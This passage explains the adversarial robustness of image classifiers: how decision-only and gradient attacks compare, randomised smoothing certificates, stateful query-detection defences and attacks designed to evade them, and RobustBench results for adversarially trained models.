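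### When the decision-only attack is the weaker test

If a model has useful gradients, a decision-only attack often finds larger perturbations than a gradient attack. Chen and colleagues report that targeted C&W had an average L2 distance of 0.96 on an undefended ImageNet network, while targeted HopSkipJump had a median of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Under the L∞ norm, BIM averaged 0.01 and HopSkipJump's median was 0.091. At a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), more than half of the images would therefore count as robust under HopSkipJump, even though the network had no defence.

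The attacks' results were closer on CIFAR-10, where images have far fewer pixels. C&W averaged 0.33, while HopSkipJump's median was 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000.

If an ImageNet defence has survived PGD, also surviving 20,000 queries of targeted HopSkipJump adds almost no evidence of robustness, because an undefended network could often do the same. The HopSkipJump test would be informative only if the attack succeeded.

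Randomness can make label-based or score-based tests even weaker. Random self-ensemble kept 78.7% accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, but BIM with averaged gradients reduced this to 23.5%. An evaluator who had run only SPSA would have ranked this defence above adversarial training.

### Randomised smoothing: a distance no attack can beat

Attacks give upper bounds on the adversarial distance, while randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard guarantee in 2019.

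Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy of the image the right label. If p is above ½, no perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winning label. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

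The proof considers the worst possible classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Before the shift, a share p of the cloud lies in the region where the classifier gives the right label. The shift removes the most votes if that region has a flat edge at right angles to δ. Even then, the share of right labels after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The argument covers every δ inside the radius, so it applies to both gradient and decision-only attacks, however many iterations they run. It holds even if the attacker can predict or average out the noise.

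In the noisy two-pixel example, σ is 0.05 and the right label appears 97.7% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, so R is 0.1, which is exactly the distance at which right and wrong labels become equally common. R equals the true distance here because the boundary is straight. If the boundary is curved, the true distance can be larger than R.

For a real network, the evaluator has to estimate p from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier gets 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies right. The evaluator can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.90, which gives

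R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

The remaining 0.1% is the stated error probability, the chance that an unlucky sample made p look too high. The radius grows only slowly with more samples. It is 0.80 if all 10,000 out of 10,000 copies get the right label, and 0.95 if all 100,000 out of 100,000 do.

The guarantee applies to a vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system takes a limited number of draws. At nine-tenths of the radius, the right label may receive only 55% of the votes on average. It would then fail to win a majority of 100 draws about 18% of the time. The system can reduce this risk by taking more draws or by declining to answer when the vote is close.

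An L2 radius of 0.32 is also too small to guarantee robustness at the L∞ sizes common in benchmarks. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally has an L2 norm about 55 times its L∞ norm, so the radius guarantees protection only against L∞ changes of up to about 1.5/255. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74.

Noise strong enough to give a useful radius can greatly reduce accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested RandMix, another random preprocessing defence with a provable guarantee, on ImageNet. It had 52.4% accuracy on unaltered images, while the undefended network had 78.0%.

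### Making attacks more expensive

A defence that leaves the adversarial distance unchanged may still force an attacker to use more queries. Random resizing and padding, for example, falls to 0% accuracy against attacks that average gradients, but it was among the most accurate ImageNet defences in the tests that Dong and colleagues ran without gradients. Requiring more queries helps when the attacker pays for each one, faces a rate limit or risks detection.

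Raising the number of queries an attack needs doesn't help against attackers who have a copy of the pipeline or who prepare their images on another network. In the CIFAR-10 tests, BIM examples made on an adversarially trained substitute reduced the JPEG pipeline's accuracy from 80.9% to 58.9%, with no queries to the pipeline during the search.

Chen and colleagues note that decision-only attacks need queries near the decision boundary. They suggest that a service might make these attacks less effective by limiting such queries or by answering "unknown" when confidence is low.

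In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to spot a series that looks like an attack. They also introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to evade such monitoring. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the service extracts features from each query, compares them with stored ones, and uses a threshold to decide which queries are too similar. Ordinary HopSkipJump should be easy to spot because the probes in each iteration are almost identical.

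*Blacklight* (2020) reports that the first detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, partly because it reset after each detection, so an attacker with several accounts could carry on. Blacklight instead computes short codes from the images and stores them in one table shared by all accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains that a shared table matters because separate histories for each account fail if an attacker can cheaply open many accounts. Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off*.

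Attackers then adapted to the monitoring. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the direction and size of their steps so that no query is similar enough to an earlier one to cross the threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack. Monitoring may still make attacks that evade it less efficient, because they have to spread their queries out and longer probes can be less accurate. Evaluators would have to measure this effect with attacks designed for the monitor.

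A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* gives the example of security camera stills, which are naturally similar. It also discusses a monitor that flags accounts with many queries near the decision boundary, but an attacker who can produce such queries is probably already close to an adversarial example.

### Current results for trained defences

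*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The table gives the model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in each category, and the best accuracy of any network without adversarial training.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
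|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (L∞) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 (L2) | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 (L∞) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (L∞) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Part of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from the choice of network. The robust models were on average less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 8.5 points for ImageNet. The newest model in the collection dates from 2024, so these figures may not reflect the best recent training methods.

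The robust accuracies in the table may be slightly too high. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the first model at 73.10%, not 75.28%, and puts another model ahead of it at 73.71%. Its leading L2 result for CIFAR-10 is 84.97%, also below Bunzel's figure. Neither source explains the difference, but RobustBench is meant to report the lowest accuracy known from any attack, while Bunzel uses AutoAttack alone. All four models use the same method, MeanSparse, so stronger attacks might lower the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures too. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, groups of minimal-perturbation attacks gave L∞ results close to AutoAttack's on such networks.

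No title in RobustBench's L∞ table for CIFAR-10 recognisably names a preprocessing defence, and Bunzel describes all 186 models as adversarially trained. The leaderboard's rules exclude most preprocessing because they generally require a defence to have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. Rounding breaks the first condition, and random cropping and diffusion purifiers break the second, but a fixed blur could meet all three.

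Croce and colleagues adopted these rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing. The rules exclude most other preprocessing defences before any attack runs, so their absence doesn't show how they would perform under attack.
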